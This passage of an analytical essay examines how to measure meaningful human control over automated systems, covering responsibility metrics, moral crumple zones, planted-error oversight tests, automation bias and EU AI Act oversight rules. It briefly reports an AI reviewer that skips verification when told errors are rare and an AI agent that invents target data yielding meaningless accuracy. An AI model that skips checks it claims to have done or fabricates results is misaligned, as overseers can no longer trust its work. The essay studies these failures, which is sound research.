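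They set no minimum level for any of the four properties, and say that deciding how much is enough generally requires a thorough qualitative analysis of the particular setting. The properties are therefore useful to a regulator for organizing an assessment, but they don't provide a threshold for passing it.

### Calvert's principles and framework

Calvert (2025) tried to bring these strands together in a way that would work for any autonomous system. He reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related concepts, and consulted six experts. From this he derived nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others are to:

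- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away;
- consider the whole system, including its institutions;
- use the concept for evaluation as well as design;
- keep updating both the machine and the people;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make the roles of human and machine explicit;
- provide backups in case something fails.

The last of these is new to the theory, as Calvert acknowledges. It is plausible for a surgical robot, but a backup could itself be a machine that no human controls.

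His framework places the technology and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the physical environment. Government, regulators and society are further out. An assessor identifies these parts, then examines the people close to the machine and those further away, and finally assesses tracing and tracking. This produces a diagram of who can influence what rather than a score.

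Such a diagram can still reveal faults. In the town with the shuttles, it would show whether the council has any way to get new speed rules into the software. Calvert calls changes of this kind *explicit distal updating*. An inspector can check that the route exists and time how long a rule takes to reach the shuttles. But the diagram doesn't show whether the rule is good, and an arrow from "society" to "government" may stand for very little influence. Calvert grants that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because someone still has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

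He also describes *implicit proximal updating*, in which users and machines improve through experience. This is reasonable for users, although a driver whose car has never made a mistake may also learn to stop watching the road. It is more doubtful for machines, given Matthias's original worry that a machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways nobody chose. A shuttle that responded to children in 90% of trials in March may respond less often in June if it has learned over a quiet spring that the pavement by the school is usually empty. The council would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever the shuttle's behaviour might have changed.

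## The human's share in determining the outcome

The tests for tracking and tracing don't measure how much the human affects the outcome. The official who signs whatever the software drafts, for instance, has no influence on it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a number for this influence, called *causal responsibility*. The term means a person's actual contribution to an outcome, as distinct from duty, blame or legal liability.

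### Uncertainty as a quantity

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, build the number from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. An event with probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p*, counted in bits. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and an event that happens one time in four carries 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise. For a decision that comes out as yes with probability *p* and otherwise as no, it is

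H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 if one comes up 90% of the time, and 0 if the answer is always the same.

*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If a caseworker always follows the software's recommendation, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows her decision, so the conditional entropy is 0.

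### From entropy to the human share

Let Z stand for what finally happens. The measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The automation variables are everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected. The model assumes that nothing else inside the system adds randomness, so any uncertainty these variables leave must come from the human. Dividing by the total uncertainty gives a share between 0 and 1. If the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and a person takes the final decision, X, the formula reduces to

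Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose the software in a benefits office recommends granting half of the applications and refusing the other half, and the caseworker overrides 5% of each kind of recommendation. She still grants half overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision 95% of the time, which leaves 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so her share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29.

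| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 5% of cases | 0.29 |
| 20% of cases | 0.72 |
| 50% of cases | 1 |

The official who signs every refusal unread correctly gets a share of 0. But the share also depends on the mix of cases. If the software recommends refusing only one application in ten, and the caseworker again overrides 5% of each kind of recommendation, her share rises to 0.49 because the outcomes were less uncertain to begin with. Comparing two offices by this number would therefore be unfair unless their software makes a similar mix of recommendations.

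### A simulated weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated weapon system. A machine classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target, and an operator who has her own information decides whether to engage it. Both observe something that tends to be higher for targets, such as the strength of a signal. Each one's *sensitivity*, or d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average values for targets and non-targets. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, a d′ of 1 classifies about 69% of cases correctly, and a d′ of 2.3 about 87%.

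If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her share in determining the outcome falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times hers, her share is close to 0. A designer could therefore raise the operator's share by replacing the machine with a less sensitive one. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what she already knows.

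Her share also rises if her preferences differ from the designers', for example if she cares most about sparing civilians and they care most about not missing a target. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10% when her threshold and the designers' are similar. It rises to 40–50% when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, because she can no longer accept the machine's advice as given.

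If time is ignored, in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs can produce the same share, because in both the operator receives the same information and has the last word. But suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator agrees with it whenever she responds but is too slow to respond to a fifth of the alerts. On the loop, the weapon fires anyway, so the outcome always follows the machine and her share is 0. In the loop, her silence stops the strike, so her slowness alone raises her share to 0.37.

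The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, so learning and fatigue can distort the result. It assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is, and that her information and the machine's are unrelated except that both depend on the same object. For example, she might see the object's shape while the machine picks up its radio signals. But in an office, the caseworker and the software often read the same file. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lets this overlap vary from none to complete and allows for people who count the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is intermediate, such people do worse with a weak AI than without AI.

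### Coin tossers and careful checkers

A caseworker who tosses a coin for every application decides independently of the software's recommendations, so her share is 1, the highest possible. Her colleague studies every file and would overrule any mistake, but his share is 0 because the software never makes one and he always agrees with it.

The formula gives equally odd results in other cases. A caseworker who always does the opposite of what the software recommends also scores 0, because the recommendation perfectly predicts her decision. A caseworker who refuses everybody has no score, because the formula divides 0 by 0. An officer who vetoes a weapon's recommendation once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.001, even if that veto saved a school.

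Douer and Meyer can reply that they are measuring causal responsibility, not moral responsibility. This answers the case of the coin tosser well, since the software has no effect on what happens to her applicants, even though tossing a coin is a terrible way to decide. The reply is weaker for the careful checker, because causation also concerns what would have happened otherwise, and he would have changed the outcome if the software had made a mistake. The measure averages over the cases that arise, so it misses a safeguard that has not yet been needed.

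Douer and Meyer's measure does not reliably distinguish influence from agreement, even when it is used only to measure causal influence. Suppose 40% of a factory's items are defective, and a machine classifies 87% of all items correctly. A flawless inspector who never looked at the machine would score only about 0.55, because the two would usually agree. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) divides the information that a human and an AI carry about an outcome into four parts: what only the human has, what only the AI has, what both have, and what emerges only when the two are combined. According to the paper, the remainder after subtracting everything the AI has is not the same as what only the human has. Douer and Meyer's "unique" human contribution is a remainder of this kind, so it leaves out what both have and includes what emerges from the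 combination.

An older measure, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, does consider what would have happened otherwise. A person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make her own action decisive. If a committee approves a plan by 11 votes to 0, five other members would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each member scores 1/6. The careful checker and the official who signs everything unread both score 1, because each one's decision was decisive as things stood. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas designers need an average over future cases. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also compares an action with an alternative, but accounts for what each party knew, which could help to distinguish the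 checker from the official.

Douer and Meyer also propose using their measure to gauge the level of meaningful human control, because they assume that such control requires some causal responsibility. The example of the careful checker is a reason to doubt that assumption. Even if it is true, influence isn't sufficient for control, as the case of the coin tosser shows. The measure seems most useful as a warning, since a share near 0 means either that the person is a rubber stamp or that the machine leaves her little to correct. Finding out which requires cases in which the machine is wrong.

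### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The weapon results describe a perfectly rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared such predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how the machine had classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item and two for accepting a defective one. Each student judged 100 items with a poor machine and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 in each set were mainly for practice.

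The researchers controlled the students' own sensitivity by changing how much the heights of sound and defective items overlapped.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two machines with a d′ of 2.3. One had the threshold that best suited the students' payoffs. The other was set to miss so few defects that it flagged 65% of the sound items. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12% with the first machine and 73% with the second. Their actual shares were 43% and 85%.

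Across the six combinations of student and machine, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far too low. The model underestimated the students' share by more than 30 points both times that weak students worked with a much better machine that shared their preferences, which is also the situation that worries people most about advanced AI. In the first experiment, these students and their machine together achieved a d′ of 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3, so the students' extra influence made the decisions worse than if they had obeyed the light every time.

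To measure felt responsibility, the researchers asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they had relied on the machine and how much it had contributed. After scores were reversed where necessary, weak students felt more responsible with the poor machine (4.3) than with the good one (2.5). Felt and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 over the six combinations. But the students seem to have based their answers mainly on how good they thought the machine was, and less on what they had contributed. They also learned after every item whether they had been right, which a caseworker or a commander seldom does. People without that feedback may judge their share much less accurately.

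### Judging a single event

The human's average share in determining outcomes is little help to an inquiry into one decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given that many such systems produce many false alarms.

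They offer two measures for a single event. One is the person's share in the information behind the decision. In their example, one case in five is genuine, and the system flags a case. Judging by the flag alone, the chance that it is genuine is 72%. The person's own observation alone puts it at 1%, and the two combined put it at 8%. The share compares how far the combined estimate lies from each of the separate ones:

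share = distance from the system's estimate / (distance from the system's estimate + distance from the person's own estimate)

Douer and Meyer use a standard distance between probability distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here the distances are 0.58 and 0.16, and the person's share is 79% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Her evidence had most of the influence even though the system was generally more accurate than she was. The calculation assumes that she combined the evidence ideally, so her share reflects the information in her observation rather than how she actually reasoned.

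The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of her action − expected value of the best action)

Ignoring the flag had an expected value of 7.6 points, and accepting it had −8.4. Ignoring it was therefore the best action and scores 1, even though the case turned out to be genuine and cost her 20 points. Scoring actions by expected value protects people from being blamed in hindsight. But the scores for other actions depend on the unit of measurement. Accepting the flag scores almost 0 when payoffs are in points, but 0.20 when they are in tens of points, because the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 1.6. Members of an inquiry would have to agree on the unit before calling an action 20% reasonable.

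Douer and Meyer suggest that investigators could apply both measures to the UBS case, using the error rates of the bank's system and its employees, but they don't do so themselves.

### The moral crumple zone

A person whose share in determining the outcome is 0 may still take all the blame for it. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines the work of an operator in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors fails and signals that a full tank is empty, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct.

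Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and a needless trip to check a tank costs 750. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the tank is almost certainly empty, so a trip would cost 748 shekels on average and flushing only 11. The best policy is therefore to flush after every alert, which makes the operator's share in determining the outcome 0.

The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory, each with a different job. In the story, an operator flushed a tank that the shift supervisor, who was away from the control room, had filled half an hour earlier, wasting about 2,000 litres of milk. Of the five, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered him fully responsible, and the other three largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to show how common such views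 are.

The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called him. This has some merit, because the calculation includes only two options, flushing the tank or climbing up to look. On the same figures, a suspicious operator should call if doing so would settle the matter and cost less than about 11 shekels. So the share of 0 depends partly on which options the analyst included.

The operator in the story resembles a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a wider failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology by making it appear faultless.

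One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and primary control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they steer. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

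At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. No instrument directly showed them the cooling water level. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

Douer and Meyer's approach would reveal the dairy operator's position but probably not that of the operators at Three Mile Island. Those operators overruled the machine, which made the accident much worse, so their causal share in it was large. A high score might even have seemed to confirm the headline. But the operators lacked information, and that depended on the designers of the control room.

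Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The public heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

Experiments on how people assign blame have had mixed results. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, who blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The two results may be compatible, because a driver who is required to supervise her car breaks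 a norm whenever she fails to, even if nobody could have reacted in time.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) paired 60 students so that one did the inspection task while the other watched. The observers took too little account of the machine's abilities when judging their partners' responsibility. The students who did the task tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the machine than to their own limitations. An investigator who relies only on interviews with managers and operators may therefore get two biased accounts.

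*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests moving responsibility in such cases to the role that already holds the controls. The alternative is to give the person nearby more control. In the dairy, this might only require a display showing when somebody last filled each tank.

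## Catching and correcting the machine's errors

A careful checker and an official who signs everything unread make different decisions only when the software is wrong. Many researchers therefore call human oversight *effective* if a person notices the software's errors and can correct them.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (she isn't exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job well. An inspector can check for each of these, but can't tell from them how many errors she will catch. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying that with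 signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell errors from correct outputs (their *sensitivity*) and how ready they are to report an error (their *response bias*).

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to grant or refuse each of 1,000 applications, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation is a *hit*, and overriding a right one is a *false alarm*. Two reviewers, A and B, each see all 1,000 cases and override 60 recommendations.

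| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Hits, out of 50 wrong recommendations | 40 (80%) | 3 (6%) |
| False alarms, out of 950 right ones | 20 (2.1%) | 57 (6%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 30 | 104 |

Sensitivity is calculated as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For A this gives 0.84 − (−2.03) = 2.87. B's two rates are equal, so her d′ is 0.

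Both reviewers override 6% of recommendations, but only A provides any oversight. B would have caught as many errors by choosing 60 files to override at random. Because overriding a yes-or-no recommendation reverses it, B also turns 57 right decisions into wrong ones, and the office would make fewer than half as many mistakes without her.

Sensitivity alone doesn't determine which reviewer an office should want. A hypothetical third reviewer, C, is exactly as good as A at telling right from wrong recommendations but intervenes on weaker evidence. She catches 95% of the errors but raises about 104 false alarms. C is preferable to A only if missing an error is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless override. Someone has to judge whether it is, and it could be for a refusal that leaves a person without rent money.

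The machine's error rate matters too. If a new version of the software makes five mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and A's hit and false alarm rates stay the same, she catches four of the five but overrules 21 correct decisions. The office then makes 22 mistakes instead of five. With those rates, her review introduces more errors than it removes whenever fewer than about 2.6% of the recommendations are wrong. She could override only when she is very sure, but even with the best possible threshold, someone with her sensitivity would reduce the five mistakes only to about four.

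In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled a person who checks an automatic monitor's alerts. They found that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and person together.

### Planting known errors

In ordinary work nobody knows which 50 recommendations were wrong, or there would be no need for a reviewer. Testers can get round this by planting errors:

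1. Take closed cases on whose right outcome several experts agree.
2. Reverse the software's recommendation in some of them and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Mix both kinds into the reviewer's normal queue.
4. Count an error as caught only if the final decision is right.
5. Count the overrides of unchanged cases as false alarms.
6. Withdraw every test case before anyone acts on it.

Being able to correct an error after noticing it matters for control. A caseworker who spots a mistake but can't get her manager's permission to correct it has good sensitivity but no influence. Testers should record both what she noticed and the final decision, to distinguish her from someone who noticed nothing.

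Leaving out the fifth step makes the result hard to interpret. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI tools searched ten psychology papers for 100 planted errors. The best tool found 71 and the worst found 30. Litvak did not count false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′, and a tool that objected to almost everything might have scored highest.

The results also depend on which errors the testers plant. Every tool missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, and in all seven he had deleted something from the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the blatant planted errors than the subtle ones. Both studies tested machines, but people also find some errors harder to catch than others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues asked 20 professionals to review, without help from AI,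 a data analysis with planted defects. Fourteen noticed that the analysis, which was meant to study a product's adoption, left out everyone who didn't use the product. Only five objected to an arbitrary cut-off that was treated as a conclusion.

A tester who wants a flattering score could plant only obvious mistakes. Copying errors that the same software has made before would be fairer, and the benefits office could find these in appeals that applicants won. These errors would still leave out mistakes that no applicant noticed.

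### Rare errors, known tests and disputed answers

Planting errors supplies enough of them to measure how often a caseworker catches them. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a caseworker who decides 60 cases a day needs about eight months to see 50 errors. A caseworker who catches four of five errors might have a true hit rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. For one who catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to roughly 66–90%.

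Planting many errors in a test changes the task. Someone who usually meets one error in 200 cases may pay more attention when they meet one in 20. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people often miss rare items when they search images, so a test with many planted errors probably overstates how well people catch errors in ordinary work.

Expectations about errors affected how an AI reviewer worked in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). The reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another model and could look up any figure in the companies' published accounts. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true rate, no error got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions specified the costs of checking and of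 mistakes, so this isn't direct evidence about people. It does show that a reviewer can be excellent at detecting errors when it checks and still let them through because it expects few.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may also work in a way they couldn't sustain. Faas and colleagues gave domain experts 20 minutes to look for mistakes in 82 test answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An office can reduce the problem by telling staff that it plants errors throughout the year, but not when. It should tell them because secret tests raise moral questions, and staff who discover one may trust their managers less than they trust the software.

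The hardest cases have no agreed right answer. Suppose all 20 of Reviewer A's false alarms concerned savings in a joint account. The office's guidance counts this money in full, but A thinks the law counts only half. If a court later agrees with her, the same work counts as catching 60 of the software's 70 errors, with no false alarms. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and accept that testers must first choose a standard of fairness. Reviewers who hold a different standard will score badly for disagreeing with the testers. It seems best to leave contested cases out of the score and report separately what reviewers did with them, even though these are the cases where human judgement is supposed to matter most.

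### How well people catch errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information suggests it is wrong. One of the clearest demonstrations is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

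| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, the gap shows how far the suggestions swayed people, because somebody who ignored them would have done equally well on both sets. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of them were wrong, which is more than a hospital should accept, so we can't infer from these figures how many mistakes radiologists let through in practice.

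Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the participants' answers significantly worse whichever label it carried. Errors caused by ordinary deference would be no less harmful, but replacing the software with a human adviser might not prevent them.

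Effort and attitudes also affect how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, staff save time by agreeing. Removing that extra work is probably easier than changing people's opinions of AI.

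Attempts to make people more careful have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with physicians, tested *cognitive forcing*, which here meant requiring a physician's own assessment as well as the AI's. This took longer and did not make oversight more effective. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice that a system has gone wrong.

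AI agents add a further difficulty, because the reviewer has to judge a whole piece of work. In the main part of their study, Ma and colleagues gave the same 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and the task brief said so. By default, the agent invented this information from certain variables and then predicted it from the same variables. The resulting accuracy of about 90% looked like success but was meaningless. Fifteen people submitted a trained model, and 11 of these models had this fault, although the exact share means little with so few participants. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution.

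### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer can catch some of the machine's errors and still make the results worse by introducing others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

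The averages hide a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One team used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
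| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people departed from the AI's answers, they on balance added four mistakes per 100 cases on the hotel reviews and removed 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Reviewer A's trouble with the improved software points to another reason, which is that people checking a good machine have few errors to catch and many correct outputs they could wrongly change.

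Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, which is the arrangement most laws are written for. However, the results varied enormously between experiments, the experiments covered only tasks that researchers had chosen to study, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, that improvement means a human reviewer now lowers accuracy on more tasks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes the irony that organisations buy such systems to overcome human imperfections and then ask the same humans to supervise them.

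Rejecting an AI's good advice can be a bigger problem than accepting its bad advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, cites a 2024 study by Gaube and colleagues that concluded that relying too little on AI did more harm in medical imaging than relying on it too much. A test that plants errors but doesn't count how often people reject correct advice would miss this problem.

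In 2022, Ben Green criticized the policies themselves in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Later researchers cite him for arguing that people are sometimes incapable of such oversight, and that merely having overseers may create an illusion of control. According to In-Mind, many studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and a purely symbolic role may be enough. Applicants might therefore trust the office more because Reviewer B works there. Oversight can still work. Reviewer A removes two-fifths of the original software's mistakes, and the bird pictures show that real people can do even better. But an agency can't assume its reviewers resemble A until it has tested them.

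### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, summarise what overseers must be able to do:

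- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it, for instance with a stop button.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

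Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the Act requires a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. They see this as structurally different from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with which it is easily confused. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. If the software sends out its decisions automatically while Reviewer A watches and stops the bad ones, she may provide good oversight even though most applicants receive a decision that no human made.

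It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. So a bank clerk who signs the loan refusal may be involved too late to provide human control over that decision.

Neither article states how many errors an overseer must catch. Standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. In 2025, Langer and colleagues described two efforts still in preparation: a "trustworthiness framework" from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international committee draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105. The researchers expected testing to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist would cover whether the overseer has had training, whether someone has told her about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor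 a system for a set time while testers measured whether they detected and corrected bad outputs. Experiments need specialists and money, and the office might have to repeat them whenever the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. But B's office could get a clear result because she has a training certificate, a leaflet on automation bias and a stop button, even if her d′ is 0. It would be better to choose the method by level of risk, using planted-error tests wherever a missed mistake could do serious harm and checklists for the rest.

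The duty to remain aware of automation bias shows why the items on such a list are weak evidence. In *Counting the Bandages*, the researcher told some of the AI reviewers to treat the drafter's stated error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing. A person who can define automation bias for an auditor may also fail to check the machine's work when busy.

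### Less harm or more control

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework that Susanne Gaube and 19 colleagues published in 2026, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. It describes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, she must also leave good outputs alone, and she and the system together must do better than either would alone.

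This definition fits the purpose of Article 14, and it rules out a good deal of pretence. Reviewer B fails by it, whatever her job title. If every wrong decision does the same harm, the net benefit of a review is

errors caught − correct decisions overruled

which is 20 for Reviewer A and −54 for B. With the improved software, A's figure falls to 4 − 21 = −17. Yet A has the same access to the files, the same authority and the same ability to recognise a mistake as before. The software has changed, so the figure describes the safety of the whole arrangement more than the control that A has within it.

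Harm can also fall when human control is removed. Suppose the office dismisses A and installs a second program that catches 45 of the original 50 errors with no false alarms. Applicants are better off, but nobody reviews the decisions. This would not count as human oversight under the framework, which defines oversight as a deliberate human activity. A regulator who saw only the harm figures would still record an improvement. Someone can also have control and prevent no harm, like the commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack.

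Sensitivity comes closer to measuring control, at least when testers count only the errors that a reviewer gets corrected. It then reflects much of what the reviewer knows and whether her knowledge affects the outcome, but it doesn't show who is accountable for the decisions. A reviewer who agrees perfectly with the testers' answers is also applying the standards of whoever wrote those answers, so the human in control may be someone else. An agency that wants to know about both safety and control should report the harm prevented alongside the hit and false alarm rates.

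When the rates are poor, the framework's preconditions help locate the fault. To monitor the machine, the overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible. A caseworker who misses a planted error because the software hid the applicant's bank statement needs a different remedy from one who saw the statement and misread it.

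Some faults show up only over many decisions, as when the professor's AI agent turned away too many students. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore adds *systemic* oversight, in which developers or managers watch results over days or weeks, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Testers could check systemic oversight by planting a pattern in simulated decisions, such as a month in which one district's refusal rate gradually rises by a few percentage points, and timing how long it takes before someone questions it.

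## Counting approvals, overrides and review time

Planting errors takes preparation, but most offices already record how often staff accept or override a recommendation, how long they keep a case open and how often they interrupt a running system. Collecting these figures takes almost no work, so they are the obvious evidence of human control to show an inspector. However, each figure can be explained in opposite ways.

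| Count | A high value could mean | A low value could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations approved | The software is nearly always right, or nobody checks it | Staff catch many mistakes, or they distrust good advice |
| Override rate | Staff use their own judgement, or they follow hunches | Staff check and agree, or overriding takes a form and a manager's permission |
| Time per case | Staff read carefully, or they leave files open over lunch | Skilled staff handle easy cases, or they click without reading |
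| Interruptions | Someone is watching closely, or the system keeps going wrong | The system needs no correction, or nobody is watching |

The two benefits reviewers with the same override rate show how far apart two explanations of one figure can be.

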